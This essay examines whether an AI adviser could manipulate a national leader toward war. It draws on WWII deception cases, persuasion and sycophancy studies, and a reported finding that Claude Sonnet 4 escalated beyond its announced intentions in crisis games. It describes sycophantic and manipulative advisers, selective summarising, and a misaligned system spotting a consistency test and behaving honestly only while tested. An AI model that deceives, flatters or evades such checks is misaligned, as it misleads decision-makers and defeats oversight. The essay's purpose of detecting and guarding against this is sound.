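The evidence that knowing about a person helps a model persuade him is weaker than one might expect. In experiments on 76,977 people, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the person's starting opinion and his explanation for it, and trained them on personal details. None of these methods added more than one point to the persuasive effect. But the researchers had already decided which position the model would argue for, whereas deceivers who follow Magruder's principle use what they know about the target to choose the story itself. The experiments did not test a model that could look through a person's fears and choose the one most likely to lead him to a given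 decision.

Feedback would also come faster. The London deceivers waited for a decrypt to learn whether the Germans had accepted a story, while a chatbot gets a reply in seconds, and developers can train a system to use those replies. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model that predicted how far each answer would move the listener. Using it to choose the best of at least twelve answers at every turn made two openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, although the gain was smaller for leading commercial models.

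Garbo earned trust with accurate reports, and an AI adviser could earn it by giving honest advice for years. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot made people more accurate and more confident in their decisions. A leader whose adviser's forecasts kept coming true would have good reason to rely on it. But as with the double agent in Sobel's model, he could not tell from its record whether it would stay honest when the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved roughly this way in Payne's games. It did what it had announced 84% of the time when little was at stake, but at the middle levels of escalation it went further than it had announced 70% of the time.

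The wartime comparison may hold best where a leader loses independent channels of information, which R. V. Jones's checks require and which the Germans largely lacked in Britain. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that governments might use language models to summarise documents and predict an adversary's moves. If one system summarised the satellite photographs, the intercepts and the embassy reports, a leader could think three sources agreed when the same system had selected from all of them. The system would not need to forge anything, and the original reports would still be in the files for anyone who looked. According to *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), AI summaries of search results can already affect what ordinary readers think.

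### Where it fails

The Germans near Calais only had to keep waiting, whereas a nuclear launch is a drastic new act. The false warning of 1967 and RYAN are better precedents. The 1967 warning helped to start Egypt's mobilisation but does not explain most of what followed. RYAN caused a great deal of fear but did not lead to an attack.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's formula shows roughly how much the difference matters. Suppose a rational leader knows how his adviser selects evidence and initially puts the chance of an enemy first strike at 5%. If he would put his forces on alert at 10%, the adviser could get him to do so at most half the time. If he would launch only at 90%, the limit is about 6%. These limits would not protect a leader who wrongly trusted the adviser. Nor would they protect one who thought that striking first was his country's only hope of survival, because he might launch at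 a much lower probability than 90%. For most leaders, though, an adviser that fed their fears could produce alerts and larger arsenals much more easily than a launch.

Wartime targets also expected something that was really going to happen. The Germans of 1944 were right that the Allies would invade France, and the real preparations gave them plenty of evidence. The deceivers only had to mislead them about the place. An adviser trying to make a leader fear a first strike nobody was planning would have no such preparations to point to, only exercises, troop movements and angry speeches. RYAN shows that these can sustain a fear for years, but they are poor evidence that a missile attack is imminent.

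A leader can question an AI adviser in ways the Germans could not question Garbo, who was in London and answered by radio when it suited MI5. He can ask it for its sources at any hour. His staff can keep a complete log of what it read and told him, then look for reports it left out. They can also put the same question to another company's system, but this helps only if the two systems make different mistakes. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbot with 54 other models, its sycophancy was about average, so several models might agree with a leader because they are all sycophantic.

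Finally, other people may keep a leader from acting on fear. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in one way or another, to leave decisions to use nuclear weapons to people. Ministers and officers may object, or at least ask for the evidence, which helps protect against a sudden false alarm. They offer less protection against one that builds slowly, because they might use the same AI system and come to share the leader's fear. Officials may also pass on a bad report or ignore a good one for their own reasons, as the cases of Golikov and Amer show.

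### Why agreement with a leader proves nothing

Suppose a president fears that a neighbouring country is about to attack, and his AI adviser writes a memorandum agreeing with him. The memorandum would read much the same whether the adviser was honest, sycophantic or manipulative. An honest adviser would agree if the evidence pointed that way, a sycophantic one because the president had made his view clear, and a manipulative one if the fear helped get him to do something else.

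Historians of Fortitude have a similar problem, since the Germans might have kept their reserves near Calais even without the deception. The historians can at least read the deceivers' own files. A president could ask his AI adviser why it agreed with him, but a manipulative system could give the same answer as an honest one.

An attack would not show whether the adviser was feeding the leader's fears either, since a sycophantic adviser is right when the leader is. If no attack came, an estimate of 30% could still have been sensible. Only a long series of forecasts could show whether the adviser's estimates were too high, and a manipulative system might forecast accurately on everything except the one decision it was trying to influence.

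### Asking again with the leader's view reversed

An official can check whether an AI system shapes its advice to suit the leader by giving several fresh copies the same evidence and changing only what they hear about the leader's opinion. This check would not have worked on a human agent. The Germans could not make Garbo forget a report and write it again after hearing that Berlin now expected a landing in Normandy.

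Researchers already do something similar. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the other 54 models the same opening messages for all 30 tasks, once from a user leaning one way and once from a user leaning the other. The random list in Batista and Griffiths' puzzle is similar to hiding the user's view, and people who saw it found the rule five times as often.

Here is how four advisers might answer if the evidence really supported a 20% chance of attack. The figures are invented.

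| Adviser | Leader fears an attack | Leader's view hidden | Leader doubts an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Sycophantic | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Manipulative, exploits a fear when it finds one | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Manipulative, always exaggerates the threat | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The check would expose the second and third advisers, because their estimates depend on what the leader thinks, but it might not show which was merely sycophantic. It would miss the last one, since a system that exaggerates to everybody is as consistent as an honest one. Somebody could catch that only by estimating the threat from the original reports without the system's help.

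Random variation is another difficulty. When Jensen and colleagues put each crisis question to a model five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Comparing one answer given with the leader's view hidden and one given with it shown would therefore prove very little. If a system recommended an alert 20% of the time with the view hidden and 30% of the time with it shown, an official would need about 300 runs of each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A computer can finish those runs in an afternoon, but someone has to plan the test before the crisis.

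It may also be hard to hide what a leader thinks. His speeches, his earlier questions and the orders he has already given would reveal it, and a file with every trace removed might look so odd that a capable system could recognise the test. A misaligned system could then answer honestly until the test was over. And some change in the estimate can be legitimate. If the president has just spoken to the neighbouring country's leader, his fear is evidence that an honest adviser should take into account.

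The check also works best on a single answer, but an adviser could do more harm by choosing slightly more worrying reports every morning for a year. Officials could test for this by giving the year's incoming reports to a fresh copy of the adviser that did not know the leader's views, then comparing the two sets of summaries. They would need the complete log, including everything the adviser decided not to pass on.

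### The case against worrying

Sceptics can point out that nobody has observed the threat. None of these experiments tested a misaligned adviser or included a national leader as a participant. In the broadest test of ordinary decisions, a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their first idea. People who used AI at least weekly moved further than the rest, so experience does not seem to make users more gullible. They also rated the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. That fits badly with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that people prefer flattery, and suggests that users may want some agreement but not too much.

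The most dramatic results concern small shifts in opinion and acts that take little effort, such as signing a petition. Starting a war is a far bigger step, and leaders have experienced staff and sources of their own. Knowing someone's opinion has so far made AI systems hardly any more persuasive. Models almost never recommend using nuclear weapons when asked for advice, and developers have shown they can make a model refuse to argue for falsehoods.

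Human advisers also set a low standard. Golikov doctored warnings out of fear, and Zeira may have misled his own commander. An AI adviser has no career to protect, and officials can test it hundreds of times, which a human adviser might resent. A leader who replaced flattering advisers with a mildly sycophantic chatbot might well be better informed.

This is a strong case against expecting today's ordinary chatbots to frighten a leader into war, but it is weaker against a misaligned system. The safeguards in the experiments worked because the models followed their instructions, which a misaligned system might stop doing. The results on personal information come from models arguing for a position someone else had chosen. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, people seem to have done well despite the flattery because the chatbot also told them useful things they had overlooked. A misaligned adviser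 would decide which of those things to mention.
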